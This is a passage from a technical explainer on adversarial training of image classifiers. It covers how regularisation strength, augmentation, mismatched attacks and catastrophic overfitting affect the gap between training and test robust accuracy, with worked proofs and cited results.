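Light regularisation lowers training accuracy by 25 points and the gap by 31, so test accuracy rises by 6. Going from light to medium lowers training accuracy by another 15 points but the gap by only 12, so test accuracy falls by 3. Medium and heavy regularisation are both too strong, because light regularisation gives higher test accuracy. Medium is still 3 points better than none, so an over-regularised network can be better than an unregularised one. A developer who picked the smallest gap would choose heavy regularisation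 and lose 14.5 points of robust accuracy.

The gap also limits how much test accuracy can gain from strengthening the same regularisation. If training accuracy does not rise and the gap does not become negative, test accuracy can rise by at most the current gap. At the medium setting in the invented sweep, stronger regularisation could therefore add at most 4 points. The gap sets no similar limit on the gain from weaker regularisation, which is the gain that matters for judging whether a network is over-regularised.

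Real training logs show the same pattern. A shorter run fits the training set less closely, so shortening training acts like stronger regularisation. Rice, Wong and Kolter's code repository, *robust overfitting* (2020), includes logs of both accuracies after every pass. In one CIFAR-10 run of 150 passes, the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.006 after pass 100.

| End of pass | Training robust accuracy (%) | Test robust accuracy (%) | Logged gap (points) |
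|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 46.98 | 46.75 | 0.23 |
| 106 | 58.14 | 53.99 | 4.15 |
| 150 | 67.03 | 50.07 | 16.96 |

Matched gaps might differ from these by a few points. Stopping at pass 99 would have given almost no gap, but seven more passes, most of them at the lower learning rate, raised test accuracy by 7.2 points. The copy at pass 106 was the most robust in the run and had a small positive gap. After that, training accuracy rose by another 8.9 points and test accuracy fell by 3.9, so the gap grew by 12.8.

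### Weight penalties, cutout and mixup

Rice and colleagues varied the strength of several regularisation methods to see whether any could prevent robust overfitting. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and did not stop any run early, so that only regularisation could limit the overfitting.

Two of the methods penalise large weights. The ℓ1 penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many weights to zero. The ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, is λ times the sum of the squared weights. The other two methods are cutout and mixup. Cutout masks a square of the image and is stronger when the square is larger. Mixup blends two images and their labels, with a parameter α that controls how even the blend tends to be.

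The table gives the results at each method's best setting. The final errors of the four methods are averages over the last five passes.

| Method | Settings tried | Final robust test error (%) | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final clean test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | – | 46.9 | 46.7 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 0.000005 to 0.005 | 53.0 | 48.6 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 0.0005 to 5 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 15.7 |
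| Cutout | side of 2 to 20 pixels | 48.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | α of 0.2 to 2.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 23.3 |

None of the methods made the best checkpoint much more robust. The lowest robust errors with ℓ2, cutout and mixup are within half a percentage point of the lowest without them, and the lowest with ℓ1 is about two points higher. The methods instead changed how much robustness the network lost after its best epoch.

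Rice and colleagues tried four ℓ1 strengths. The network clearly overfitted with the two smaller ones. With the two larger ones, the training and test curves appeared to coincide, but performance was much worse. The ℓ2 penalty gave the same pattern. Robust overfitting occurred at strengths up to 0.05, while at 0.5 and above the gap disappeared but the final robust error was higher. They concluded that neither penalty could fully remove the harm from robust overfitting without drastically over-regularising the network.

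The figures for the ℓ2 penalty are less certain than the others because the paper by Rice and colleagues reports them inconsistently. Its main table gives a final error of 55.2% and a lowest error of 46.4%, but lists the difference as 55.2 instead of 8.8. An appendix to the preprint gives the final error as 51.4% but the difference as 8.8, which is consistent only with a final error of 55.2%. The paper gives the best penalty strength as 0.005 in a figure caption and 0.05 in the text. The conference version keeps the misprint and both strengths. With either final error, the ℓ2 penalty did worse than early stopping.

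Larger Cutout patches reduced robust overfitting, but no patch size eliminated it. The final network was most robust with patches 14 pixels on a side, which cover about a fifth of the image when they fall entirely inside it. Patches of 16 to 20 pixels reduced overfitting further but made the final network less robust. Choosing the patch size that minimised overfitting would therefore have made the patches too large.

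Mixup's curves were noisy, but its robust test error kept falling throughout training, so the 2.8-point gap between its best and final robust error may partly reflect fluctuations between training passes. However, its final error on unaltered images was about five points higher than with early stopping.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also finds, for similar methods, that avoiding robust overfitting does not make a method the best. Robust accuracy declined during training with cutout but not with mixup, yet the best copy of the model trained with cutout was more robust than the best one trained with mixup. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, avoided robust overfitting and reached a higher peak robust accuracy than mixup.

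The ranking changed when the researchers added weight averaging, which means they evaluated the network using a running average of its recent weights instead of the latest ones. Mixup's best robust accuracy was well below that of padding and cropping without averaging, but ended up higher with it, because the averaged mixup network kept improving while the averaged padding-and-cropping network slowly got worse. Whether a given amount of augmentation is too strong can therefore depend on the rest of the training setup.

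### A second sweep of weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, repeated the weight-decay experiment with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They set aside a tenth of the training images for validation and trained the network with many different strengths of weight decay.

Ghiasi and colleagues found that small values led to robust overfitting. Large values prevented it, but the networks fitted the training data less well, as their higher robust training loss shows, and their robust accuracy on the validation set was lower. The best value was 0.00089, and even there the validation loss rose late in training. A developer who increased the value until every sign of overfitting disappeared would therefore have gone past the most robust setting.

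They then changed the way weight decay works. With ordinary weight decay, the coefficient stays the same throughout training, while the gradient of the classification loss changes in size. Their adaptive version recalculates the coefficient at every step:

$$\lambda_t = c\,\frac{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights at step t, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the robust classification loss, and c is a constant that the developer chooses. The penalty's pull on the weights stays in fixed proportion to that of the classification loss, so it weakens or strengthens with the gradient.

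| Dataset | Robust accuracy with the best fixed coefficient (%) | Robust accuracy with the adaptive version (%) | Clean accuracy, fixed (%) | Clean accuracy, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.19 | 50.03 | 84.31 | 87.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.53 | 27.15 | 60.15 | 61.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.73 | 19.74 | 47.87 | 48.46 |

These robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, so the improvement is unlikely to come from networks that resist only PGD. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version also made the overall size of the weights five times smaller. That network would seem the more heavily regularised of the two by weight size alone, but it is more accurate both with and without an attack.

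A sweep can therefore find the best strength for one method without finding the best network. Ordinary weight decay worked best at 0.00089, but switching to a different form of weight decay added nearly five points.

### Harder augmentation

Augmentation methods have no common scale of strength, since a patch size cannot be compared with an angle of rotation. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, created one by measuring how much an augmentation helps an attacker. They took a network M that had learned from unaugmented images under adversarial training, and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD on the test images, first as they were and then after augmentation:

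$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of } M \text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

If M scores 50% on the original images and 40% on rotated ones, the rotation has a hardness of 1.25. A rotation that cut the score to 25% would have a hardness of 2. The same rotation can be harder for one network than for another.

Li and Spratling used this scale to set most of 12 image transformations to seven matching levels of hardness, and trained a separate network for each transformation and level. They also kept variety constant. For example, their version of cutout masked the same place in every image, because moving the patch would add variety as well as hardness. In another experiment, they compared five combinations of augmentations, from simple flips and crops to schemes with many transformations and a large cutout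 patch.

Robust overfitting, which they measured by the best-to-final drop, generally became milder as hardness increased. Final accuracy went through roughly three phases:

| Hardness | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best-to-final drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | rises | rises | shrinks |
| Moderate | falls | rises | shrinks |
| High | falls | falls | shrinks |

In the first phase, the network still has enough capacity to fit the altered images and benefits from the more complex data. This phase occurred with only some transformations.

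In the second phase, according to Li and Spratling, the network can no longer fit the harder images while also keeping its output stable under attack, so clean accuracy falls. Robust accuracy still rises if the boundary error shrinks faster than clean accuracy falls. A loss of clean accuracy alone therefore does not show that a network is over-regularised in the sense used here.

The third phase appeared with the hardest combinations. The loss of clean accuracy now outweighed the benefit from reduced overfitting, and robust accuracy fell too. These combinations were also more varied, but variety raised both accuracies in Li and Spratling's other experiments, so it cannot explain the decline. (They used AutoAttack for this comparison because one of the schemes, AutoAugment, had misled PGD.)

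The level of hardness at which robust accuracy begins to fall depends strongly on the network's capacity, so a setting that works well for a larger network may not suit a smaller one. A few transformations, including colour changes and sideways or vertical shifts, behaved irregularly at some levels. The experiment shows that overfitting can keep shrinking after regularisation has become too strong, though overfitting here is measured by the best-to-final drop rather than the gap.

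### More varied augmentation

Variety, which Li and Spratling call diversity, reduced overfitting without the same cost. They increased it in three ways while keeping average hardness about the same:

- **More types of transformation.** For each image, training picked one transformation at random from a set of up to ten. Larger sets gave a smaller best-to-final drop and higher clean and robust accuracy. The effect was stronger with harder transformations.
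- **More positions.** A 4 × 4 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image in about 800 places. Letting the patch move around, instead of fixing it in one place, greatly reduced the drop and raised both accuracies at almost every level of hardness.
- **More varied strength.** Training drew the strength at random from a range instead of using its midpoint every time. This clearly reduced overfitting for cutout, cropping and rotation. For the other transformations it made no significant difference to overfitting or robustness, though it raised clean accuracy in almost every case.

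Making augmentation harder or more diverse reduces overfitting, but harder augmentation can also make the network fit its task less well, because it moves the training images further from those the network will later be given. Beyond some point, this harm outweighs the benefit. More diverse augmentation makes any one version of an image difficult to memorise, but does not make the average version harder. Li and Spratling therefore designed an augmentation scheme with high diversity and a hardness suited to the network. At the end of training, it gave higher robust accuracy than ordinary flips and crops did with early stopping.

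Additional images provide variety that transforming existing images cannot. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, and this was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. The lowest robust test error fell to 40.2%, more than six points below the best that early stopping achieved on the original data. The final error averaged 47.1%, but most of the gap between the lowest and final errors came from picking the luckiest pass, not from severe robust overfitting. Test error varied by almost ten points from pass to pass even after training error had levelled off, and the smoothed curve was nearly flat, so stronger regularisation would have been the wrong response.

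### Adversarial changes to the weights

Regularisation can also act on the weights during each update. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, does this by attacking the weights as well as the images. Each update has four steps:

1. Run PGD on a batch of training images as usual.
2. Change the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the robust loss on those images. The change to each layer may be no larger than a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights.
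3. Compute the gradient of the robust loss at the changed weights.
4. Undo the change and use this gradient to update the original weights.

Training then favours weights whose robust loss stays low when they shift a little. If a network classifies a hard training image correctly only at very precise weight values, a small harmful change to the weights can make it misclassify the image, so memorising that image does less to reduce the training loss.

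The permitted size of the weight change acts as λ. When it is zero, AWP is ordinary adversarial training. When it is very large, the attack on the weights can ruin the network's predictions whatever it has learned, and training makes little progress. As with other methods, the developer has to compare trained networks to find a useful value between these extremes.

Li and Spratling list AWP among the methods that reduce robust overfitting. AWP still had a gap of 6.9 points in Luo and colleagues' comparison of training methods, so a method can reduce overfitting and leave a clearly positive gap. Li and Spratling also report that their own augmentation scheme, combined with weight averaging, was considerably more robust than almost all of the leading regularisation methods they compared it with.

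### Noise in the gradient

A simpler approach is to add Gaussian noise to the gradient at every weight update. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) did this in *What You See is What You Get*, using otherwise ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10. The noise makes it harder for the weights to settle on values that suit particular training images.

Adding noise reduced the robust generalisation gap from about 30 points to under 10 at every noise level that Kulynych and colleagues tried. A small amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, gave higher robust test accuracy than training without noise and did about as well as early stopping. Robust accuracy fell as they increased the noise.

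The gap was therefore under 10 points with both the helpful amount of noise and the harmful amounts. Between no noise and the small amount, the gap fell by more than 20 points and test accuracy rose, so training accuracy must have fallen by less than the gap did. The remaining gap was less than 10 points, but training accuracy could still fall a long way with more noise.

The idea for the experiment came from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a training method's result depends very little on any single example. Let κ measure how weak the guarantee is. Changing one training example may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\kappa}$, so a smaller κ means stronger privacy. Kulynych and colleagues proved that, on average over training sets, the robust generalisation gap of such a method satisfies

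$$|G| \le 100 \cdot \frac{e^{\kappa}-1}{e^{\kappa}+1}$$

in percentage points. When κ is 0.1, the average gap is at most 5 points in either direction. When κ is 1, the limit is 46 points, which is too loose to be much use. The result applies to any attack, and to any other score between 0 and 1 that one can calculate for a single example.

Kulynych and colleagues value a small gap mainly because it makes training performance a reliable guide to test performance. A developer could find a weakness in the training results, correct it, and expect the correction to carry over to new data. Their noise experiment on CIFAR-10 lacks the formal guarantee, however, because it does not cap each example's influence on the gradient, as private training does. They left this step out because full privacy often reduces accuracy.

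The guarantee covers the gap but not the training or test accuracy. Even a training method that ignores its data satisfies the guarantee, with κ equal to zero.

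## Whether regularisation by itself can make the gap negative

If training finds the exact minimum of the average robust loss plus a fixed penalty on the weights, the expected gap in robust loss is zero or positive, however strong the penalty is. The expected gap is the average over all the training sets that could have been drawn. In theory, then, too strong a penalty of this kind does not explain a negative gap, although excessive regularisation is a common explanation for one. The guarantee is weaker for other kinds of regularisation and for networks that have not reached the minimum.

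### Comparing two training sets

Let z be a labelled example and h(θ, z) the robust loss on it when the network has weights θ. Let $R_S(\theta)$ be the average of h over a training set S of n examples, and $R(\theta)$ the average of h over the population. Let P(θ) be the penalty, including its strength. Training returns the weights A(S) that minimise $R_S(\theta) + P(\theta)$.

The proof compares the weights from the original training set with those from a second training set S′ of the same size, drawn independently from the same population. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls S′ a "ghost sample" because nobody ever collects it.

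1. A(S) has the lowest possible penalised loss on S, so the weights fitted to S′ cannot do better there:

$$R_S(A(S)) + P(A(S)) \le R_S(A(S')) + P(A(S'))$$

2. Average both sides over all possible pairs of training sets. S and S′ come from the same population and go through the same training procedure, so the average penalty is the same for both. The two penalties cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_S(A(S))] \le \mathbb{E}[R_S(A(S'))]$$

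3. The left side is the expected training loss. On the right, the weights come from S′ and the examples from S, which training never used, so the right side is the expected test loss. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R(A(S)) - R_S(A(S))] \ge 0$$

The unpenalised version is a standard exercise. It appears in Carnegie Mellon University's *Homework 2* (2014) for linear regression, and as *Ex. 2.9* in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Adding a penalty changes only the second step. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, so it holds for deep networks as well as linear models. It also holds for robust loss, because the attacker maximises the loss on each example separately.

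The proof sets a floor of zero under the expected gap. For some models there is also a ceiling that comes down as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, meaning that it has a single bowl shape, and changes by at most ρ per unit change in them. With the penalty λ‖θ‖², the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that the expected gap is at most

$$\frac{2\rho^2}{\lambda n}$$

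Doubling λ halves this upper bound. The result also holds for the robust loss of a linear classifier. That loss is convex because the maximum of several convex functions is convex, and Wang and colleagues show that it inherits the limit ρ from the ordinary loss. The bound does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. But if a penalty were strong enough to hold a network's weights at zero whatever the data, the network would not depend on the training set, and the expected gap would be zero.

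### A worked example: estimating a mean

The smallest useful case has no attack and no network. Someone draws n numbers from a population with mean μ and variance σ², and estimates the mean by choosing the m that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - m)^2 + k m^2$$

The penalty strength k pulls the estimate towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives $m = \bar{x}/(1+k)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the sample average.

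Statisticians call the expected gap the "optimism" of the training error, a term that Brad Efron coined, according to the University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*. For squared loss, Efron's formula, as NTNU's *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning* gives it, is

$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is an observed value and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction for it. The covariance measures how strongly each observation pulls its own prediction towards itself. Here every prediction is $\bar{x}/(1+k)$, and its covariance with any one $x_i$ is σ²/(n(1 + k)). The expected gap is therefore

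$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+k)}$$

This is positive for every k and approaches zero as k grows. The table uses μ = 1, σ² = 1 and n = 10. The losses depend on μ, but the gap does not.

| Penalty strength k | Expected training loss | Expected test loss | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.100 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.091 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 1.175 | 1.275 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 1.791 | 1.811 | 0.020 |

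The best penalty is 0.1. At k = 9 the estimate is far too close to zero and the test loss is about two thirds higher than at the best penalty. Over-regularisation has raised both the training and test losses and brought them closer together, but the expected gap is still positive.

### Replacing one example

The proof above needs an exact minimum. A more general result, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* credits to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, holds for any training procedure. Take a training set S, replace its i-th example $z_i$ with a new one from the same population, and call the result $S^{(i)}$. Averaged over training sets, replacements and positions i,

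$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \mathbb{E}\left[h(A(S^{(i)}), z_i) - h(A(S), z_i)\right]$$

The first term is the loss on $z_i$ of a network trained without it. Since $z_i$ is unseen, this term averages to the expected test loss. The second term is the loss on $z_i$ of a network trained on it, which averages to the expected training loss.

The expected gap is thus the average amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on that same example. It is negative only if training on an example makes the network worse at it on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the expected gap can be negative for some algorithms.

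For a convex loss with the penalty λ‖θ‖², the identity also shows when the gap is strictly positive. Combining it with an inequality from *Understanding Machine Learning* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \ge \frac{\lambda n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|A(S^{(i)}) - A(S)\|^2$$

An expected gap of exactly zero would then require weights that stay the same when one training example changes.

### Early stopping

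Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the two-sample proof does not apply, but the replace-one identity does. Before the first update, the weights do not depend on the training set and the expected gap is zero. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, calculated what one small step of gradient descent does. With learning rate η, the expected gap rises by about

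$$\frac{\eta V}{n}$$

where V is the variance of the gradient from one example to another, added up over all the weights. The step follows the average gradient of the training examples, including its chance deviation from the population's gradient. Following that deviation lowers the training loss but does nothing, on average, for the test loss.

In the mean-estimation example without a penalty, gradient descent starting from an estimate of zero with η = 0.05 reaches $(1 - 0.9^t)\,\bar{x}$ after t steps, and the expected gap is $0.2(1 - 0.9^t)$. The gap is 0.02 after one step, the same as with a penalty of k = 9, and 0.13 after ten steps. It rises towards 0.2 and is never negative.

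In a network, the one-step formula is reliable only near the start of training, because the weights soon depend on the training set. After that, theory mostly gives upper bounds on the gap. For convex, smooth losses, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a bound proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by n, so the bound is smaller for shorter runs. Robust loss is less smooth, because a small change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst. Wang and colleagues' bound for adversarial training therefore has an extra term that grows with the perturbation limit ε and does not shrink with more data.

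A negative gap is still possible. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs a problem that has one. Training uses ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one example at a time, and goes through the examples once. The loss is convex, with no added penalty. Each example is a very long list of zeros and ones, and its loss is high when the weights are large at positions where the list has ones.

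The list is so long that, after every update, some position almost certainly has ones in every example used so far and zeros in every later one. Koren and colleagues designed the loss so that the next update changes the weight at such a position. This raises the loss on the examples already used, and later updates don't undo it because the later examples have zeros there. New examples also rarely have ones at those positions, so the test loss stays close to the best possible. With the standard step size, the expected training loss exceeds the expected test loss by an amount that does not shrink as the training set grows.

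The construction needs a loss with sharp corners and a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with the number of examples. Koren and colleagues also prove that the effect disappears if each update draws its example at random, with replacement, from the training set and the final weights are a suitable average of the weights during training. Their result shows that a negative expected gap is possible without explicit regularisation, but it does not suggest that early stopping usually produces one.

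### What the guarantee requires

The two-sample proof relies on five conditions. The mean-estimation example, again with n = 10 and a training variance of 1, shows how the gap can become negative when any of them fails.

The training and test examples must come from the same distribution. If the test numbers have the same mean but a variance of only 0.5, they are easier to predict. Without a penalty, the expected training loss is still 0.9, but the expected test loss falls to 0.6, so the gap is −0.3.

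The training and test figures must also use the same loss, the one that training minimised, without the penalty. Adding the penalty only to the training figure raises the training loss at k = 1 and μ = 1 to 1.45, while the test loss stays at 1.275, so the gap becomes −0.175 instead of 0.1. Using a stronger attack on the training set than on the test set can also make the gap negative. Augmentation and dropout change the loss that training minimises, so the proof applies only to that changed loss, measured on both sets.

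The result holds for the average over training sets, but the gap can still be negative for a single training set. *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) gives this as a reason why training error sometimes exceeds test error, especially when the training set is small. With k = 9, μ = 1 and normally distributed numbers, the gap has an average of 0.02 but a standard deviation of about 0.7, so many samples of ten numbers would give a negative gap.

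Exact minimisation matters because a procedure that doesn't minimise anything can respond perversely to its data. If someone estimated the mean as $-\bar{x}$, every observation would push the estimate away from itself, and the expected gap would be −0.2. Falling slightly short of the minimum does only limited damage, however. Let τ be the average amount by which the penalised training loss exceeds its minimum. Adding τ to the right side of step 1 and following the same steps gives

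$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \ge -\tau$$

Without a penalty, τ is the average of what Wang and colleagues call the robust optimisation gap. If the loss includes a penalty, τ measures only the part of a poor fit that comes from incomplete training. A heavy penalty may make a network fit its training set badly, but if the network has reached the minimum of the penalised loss, τ is zero and the expected gap cannot be negative.

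Finally, the penalty must not depend on the training data, because otherwise the two penalties in step 2 may not cancel. For instance, a penalty of $3(m + \bar{x})^2$ pulls the estimate towards minus the sample average. The minimum is then at $-\bar{x}/2$, and the expected gap is −0.1. That penalty is contrived, but adaptive weight decay also fails the condition, because its coefficient depends on the gradient of the training loss. Ordinary weight decay with a fixed coefficient meets it. Failing a condition removes the guarantee, but doesn't necessarily make the gap negative.

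### TRADES, label smoothing and accuracy

Three common practices fall outside the guarantee because the figure people report differs from the loss that training minimises.

TRADES adds to the clean loss a penalty, with coefficient β, on differences in the network's outputs under attack. This penalty depends on the training images, so it counts as part of the loss. At an exact minimum, the proof therefore gives

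$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap in clean loss}] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{gap in output difference}] \ge 0$$

Either gap could be negative if the other were large enough to offset it. Researchers usually report robust accuracy or robust cross-entropy, and neither appears in the inequality.

Label smoothing trains the network on soft labels. With ten categories and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct label and 0.01 for each of the others. Suppose the network matches these targets exactly on an attacked training image, but on an attacked test image it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine.

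| Image | Probability of correct label | Smoothed loss | Ordinary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Test | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The smoothed loss is higher on the test image, as expected from the guarantee, but ordinary cross-entropy is lower because it does not penalise overconfidence. A developer who trained with smoothed labels and measured the gap in ordinary cross-entropy could therefore find a negative gap even if the gap in smoothed loss were positive.

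A lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy. Suppose training on an image raises the network's probability for the correct label from 0.40 to 0.45, and for one wrong label from 0.30 to 0.50. The loss on the image falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the network now misclassifies it. The gap in loss could therefore be positive while the gap in accuracy is negative.

The replace-one identity still applies to accuracy, because it holds for any score calculated on a single example. The expected gap in robust accuracy is the average amount by which training on an image raises the network's chance of classifying that image correctly under attack. If the training and test images come from the same distribution and face the same attack, this gap can be negative only if training on an image lowers that chance on average.

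## How negative gaps arise in practice and how to check them

With a fixed weight penalty, the expected gap cannot be negative at the exact minimum of the training loss, so a clearly negative gap in a training log probably has another cause. The training and test figures may come from different inputs, weights or attacks. A developer can check for all three by re-evaluating the saved network, without retraining it.

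### A logged gap of −10 points

Suppose a training log shows a robust accuracy of 45% for the last pass through the training set, and the finished network scores 55% on the test set. The logged gap is −10 points. The developer loads the final weights, switches off augmentation and dropout, and runs the same attack on the original training images. The network scores 60%, so the matched gap is +5 points, which is positive, as one would normally expect.

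Switching off the training conditions one at a time shows where the missing 15 points went. The figures here are invented too.

| Measurement on the training set | Robust accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the last pass, from the log | 45 | |
| Final weights, augmentation and dropout on | 46 | +1 |
| Final weights, augmentation on, dropout off | 48 | +2 |
| Final weights, both off | 60 | +12 |

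A different order might divide the 15 points a little differently, because augmentation and dropout can interact.

The logged gap of −10 means that the inputs during training were harder for this network than the test inputs, but not necessarily too hard. If the developer retrained with milder augmentation, test accuracy might rise to 57%, which would mean that the first network was over-regularised, or fall to 52%, which would mean that the milder setting was worse. The first log would be the same in either case.

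Li and Spratling found that the same augmentation scheme lowered robustness on one network and raised it on another. They combined AutoAugment, a set of image transformations selected by an automated search, with flips, crops and cutout, and compared this with flips and crops alone. On a narrow 34-layer network, the combination lowered the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy from 45.1% to 42.6%. On a larger 18-layer network, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 49.2%, although repeated runs varied by about half a point.

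### Augmentation, dropout and altered labels

Augmentation can greatly lower measured accuracy even when the network is unchanged. Li and Spratling base their scale of hardness on a network trained without augmentation. Under attack, it scored 46.9% on the original test images, about 45% when they rotated the images by 3 degrees, 30% at 15 degrees and 15% at 31 degrees. A network trained on rotated images would lose less accuracy, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but not the size of the effect in a typical log.

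Dropout lowers accuracy during training, and software normally switches it off for testing. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the signals inside a network, uses the current batch's averages during training and stored averages during testing.

Some methods also change the labels. Stutz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with new random labels on half of each batch. Measured against the true labels, its robust accuracy under PGD was 59.6% on the training set and 48.7% on the test set, a gap of +10.9 points.

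A log that scored the same network against the random labels would have looked very different. The label used in training is the true one 55% of the time, because a random draw from ten categories is sometimes right, and it is any particular wrong label 5% of the time. A network with accuracy a on the true labels would therefore score about

$$0.55a + 0.05(1-a) = 0.05 + 0.5a$$

For a = 59.6%, this comes to 34.8%, and the logged gap would be about −14 points. Yet the label noise helped, because this network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training was 44.6%, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary adversarially trained network. A developer who took the negative gap as proof of over-regularisation and removed the noise would have lost about seven points of robust accuracy.

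Researchers can check for all these causes by putting the saved network in evaluation mode and attacking the original training images with their original labels.

### Averages over a pass and averages of weights

Many training programs log the average accuracy over all the batches in a pass, although the weights change after every batch. If accuracy rises steadily by r points during the pass, the average is r/2 points below the accuracy of the final weights. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the logged accuracy is 45%. If test accuracy at the end of the pass is 47%, the logged gap is −2 points, but the matched gap, which uses the final weights for both accuracies, is +3 points.

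The lag from averaging training accuracy over an epoch is largest early in training and just after a cut in the learning rate, and is usually tiny late in training. In the run that Rice and colleagues logged, training accuracy rose by only about 0.2 points per epoch after epoch 106, so the average would have lagged by about 0.1 points, which is too little to explain a gap of −10 points at the end of such a run.

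A related mismatch arises when the test figure comes from a running average of the weights and the training figure from the latest weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, evaluated both versions of one network every 100 batches. At one point the latest weights scored 11% under PGD-10, while the averaged weights scored between 44% and 46%. This difference is extreme because training had just failed. Using the same saved weights for both figures avoids the mismatch.

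### Attacks of different strength

A developer may train against PGD-10 but use a quicker, weaker attack for routine tests. This attack finds fewer adversarial examples, so test accuracy looks too high and the gap too low.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under several attacks with a limit of 16/255. Accuracy was 44.0% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. It was 34.2% under PGD-10, 20.8% under PGD-50 and 14.6% under AutoAttack. If a network like this were equally robust on the training and test sets, measuring training accuracy with PGD-10 and test accuracy with FGSM would give a gap of about −10 points.

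To rule this out, the developer has to match the attack's perturbation limit, number of steps, step size and number of random restarts, not just its name.

### Catastrophic overfitting: a weak attack in training

The opposite mismatch, with a weaker attack in training than in testing, makes the gap look too large. The mismatch is most extreme in single-step training. Some developers train against FGSM because it needs one gradient calculation to attack each batch, while PGD-10 needs ten. This training can fail suddenly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

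Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Within one epoch, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network remained robust to FGSM. Over 100 batches during the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) also reports that clean accuracy stays high, so a developer can't detect the collapse from clean accuracy or the training log.

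Pan also moved step by step from the averaged weights, which were still robust, to the latest ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this path, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to bring the weights back.

Zhao and colleagues propose that the FGSM perturbation comes to carry information about the correct label. They compare it to a backdoor trigger, a pattern planted in training data that makes a network give a chosen answer. One of their CIFAR-100 networks was more accurate after FGSM (47.4%) than on clean test images (39.4%). When they added a training term that discouraged perturbations from sharing a pattern within each class, the collapse no longer occurred.

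The effect on the gap is easiest to see by splitting it in two:

$$A_{\text{train}}^{\text{FGSM}} - A_{\text{test}}^{\text{PGD}} = \left(A_{\text{train}}^{\text{FGSM}} - A_{\text{test}}^{\text{FGSM}}\right) + \left(A_{\text{test}}^{\text{FGSM}} - A_{\text{test}}^{\text{PGD}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the matched gap under FGSM. The second compares two attacks on the same test images, so it does not measure generalisation from training images to new ones. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment at 16/255, the final network scored 76.62% on the test set under FGSM and 0% under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack, so the second bracket is 76.62 points. The first can be at most 23.38 points because training accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The change of attack therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the apparent gap.

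Zhao and colleagues tried an ℓ2 penalty, and the network still lost its robustness late in training. A developer who mistook this loss for ordinary overfitting might therefore increase weight decay without preventing it.

A slightly stronger test attack may not expose the problem either. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% even though ten-step PGD defeated the network. The developer should run PGD with at least ten steps, and preferably AutoAttack, on both the training and test sets.

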